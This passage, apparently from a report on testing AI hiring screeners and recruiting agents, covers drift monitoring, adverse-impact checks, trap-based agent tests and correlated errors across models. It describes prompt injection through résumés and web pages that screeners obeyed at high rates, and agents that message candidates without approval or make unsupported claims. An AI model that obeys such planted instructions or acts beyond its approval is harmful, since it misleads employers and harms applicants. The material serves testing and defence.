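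A staged roll-out tests the whole process, including the recruiters. The employer uses the screener for a random half of its vacancies, then compares the two halves on time taken, who was hired and how they later performed. Assigning whole vacancies works better than splitting the applicants for one job, because those applicants compete and a place gained by one group is lost to the other. The Philippine interview experiment shows how much random assignment can establish with 67,000 applicants, but a smaller trial may establish less.

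Employers with few hires can pool their data. Twenty companies that each hire ten backend engineers a year would together have 200 hires after one year, enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. They would have to use the same screener configuration and the same measure of performance. They would also have to compare engineers only within each company, so that lenient managers at one company don't distort the result. The pooled average may still not apply to every company. For example, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings.

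A small employer can realistically run a silent trial and take part in a pooled study. A large employer has no good reason to skip random advancement or a staged roll-out, because it has enough cases to learn from both.

### Why a test result expires

A test result may no longer hold if the model, prompt, job or applicants change. A new model version can grade more harshly, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with student essays. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding a sentence about high standards brought back a racial gap. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of two commercial systems that infer personality, in which the results for 94 people changed materially with the file format, the source of the text or the passage of time.

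Jobs change more slowly. Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31 from older data, but a newer analysis of studies from this century found 0.23. The decline of manufacturing and the spread of teamwork may explain the difference, according to the newer analysis. Applicants also change, for instance when more of them write with AI. This does not necessarily raise scores. Zhao and Wei cite a study of tests in regular use that found almost no change in average scores after ChatGPT's release.

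An employer can tell a change in the system from a change in the applicants by rerunning a fixed set of, say, 200 past applications every week and before any planned update. The set should contain the original PDFs so that the test also covers the parser. The employer should compare the results for each application, because the average score can stay the same while some applicants gain and others lose. If rerunning the unchanged system alters 4 of the 200 verdicts but an update alters 24, recruiters should read those 24 applications before the update goes live.

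The employer should also track new applications, including the share that advance and the share with missing fields. If the share that advance falls from 30% to 20% while results on the fixed set stay stable, the cause is probably a change in the applicants or the job.

An employer has to check for adverse impact in each job separately. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed four million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers, using online games instead of résumés. With all positions pooled, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8, but 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Checking many jobs also produces false alarms. An employer that runs 20 independent checks a month at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed.

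Neither kind of monitoring reveals a screener that is consistently wrong, so recruiters still need to read a random sample of applications without seeing the screener's decisions. The employer should decide in advance which findings would lead it to stop using the system and who would take over the work. Zhao and Wei point to a British government tool that checks apprenticeship advertisements and passes them to a person if the software fails. The tool was not yet in use when its record was published.

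### Recruiting agents

A recruiting agent, which searches for candidates and may write to them, can produce a good shortlist in unacceptable ways. For example, it may treat a preferred skill as a requirement, merge the profiles of two engineers with the same name, or message someone without approval. Testers who examine only the shortlist would miss all three problems. Errors also become more likely as a task gets longer. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes only about 82% of ten-step tasks without an error.

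The employer can test an agent in a closed copy of its systems, with traps planted in advance:

- two people with the same name, only one of whom knows SQL
- an outdated profile that contradicts a recent one
- a candidate who has asked the company not to contact her
- a connection that fails just after a message goes out, to see whether the agent sends it twice
- a web page with hidden instructions to recommend its owner

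Testers should log every search, source and action, along with the model version and the time. The suitable people an agent missed are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of suitable engineers on the open web. Benchmarks can therefore only compare agents with one another or with a pool of candidates that several systems found.

Hidden instructions are especially dangerous for an agent because it can act on them. Roy and colleagues tested résumé screeners with no special protection, and the models followed up to about 96% of the instructions embedded in résumés and about 65% of requests from staff without the necessary authority. Clearly separating the rules, the user's permissions and the résumé in the prompt cut these rates to as little as 6% and 1%. Such protection may weaken when an agent works with very long texts, such as dozens of web pages. Zhao and Wei cite a benchmark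 in which attacks got past defences more often in longer documents.

An employer should therefore give an agent more permissions only as evidence from testing supports them. Zhao and Wei distinguish agents that may observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval or carry it out. An employer can start by having the agent draft messages for a recruiter to approve and send, and count how often the recruiter corrects them. The recruiter has to approve each message before sending it, because nobody can take it back once a candidate has read it. However, in a small experiment cited by Zhao and Wei, with 180 runs of a simulated hiring process, neither instructions in the prompt nor a human checkpoint removed every subtle unsupported claim.

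### When many employers make the same mistake

Even a well-tested screener can contribute to a problem that no single employer can see. Suppose the backend engineer is qualified and applies to ten companies, each of whose screeners wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screener in the same way, the chance is one in five. Using different models may not solve this. Suppose 5% of qualified applicants have taken a long career break and every model rejects them for it. If the engineer is one of them, all ten companies will reject her. In all three cases, each company's own test would show the same 20% error rate.

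Different language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of 71 models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and compared a subset of the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Whether the models came from the same company made little difference, but more accurate models had more similar errors.

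The correlation between models' errors on résumés is probably somewhat too high, because if the human rating was wrong, every model that judged the résumé correctly appears to share an error. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still finds shared errors between models from different vendors, and even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

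Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case every firm was right to reject them.

Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real decisions. Of the people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% received a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of a negative recommendation for every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Every simulated applicant would have passed at least 52 of the vendor's 495 models.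 By contrast, rejections in the American experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications looked independent. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the pymetrics games predict job performance, so their results can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Unemployment does not necessarily rise when firms share a ranking of applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms with posts to fill move down the list once others have hired the top candidates. As many people then find jobs as when rankings differ, though not necessarily the same people. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of such a market, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the top-ranked applicants could choose among several offers. The firms did worst in that case and best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy made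 up for their similarity to one another.

This argument depends on firms moving down the list. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below a fixed cutoff of 70 will never reach the engineer, even if the post stays empty. Advancing some rejected applicants at random would help her as well as the people testing the screener. If each of the ten companies interviewed a random 2% of the applicants it had rejected, she would have an 18% chance of at least one interview.
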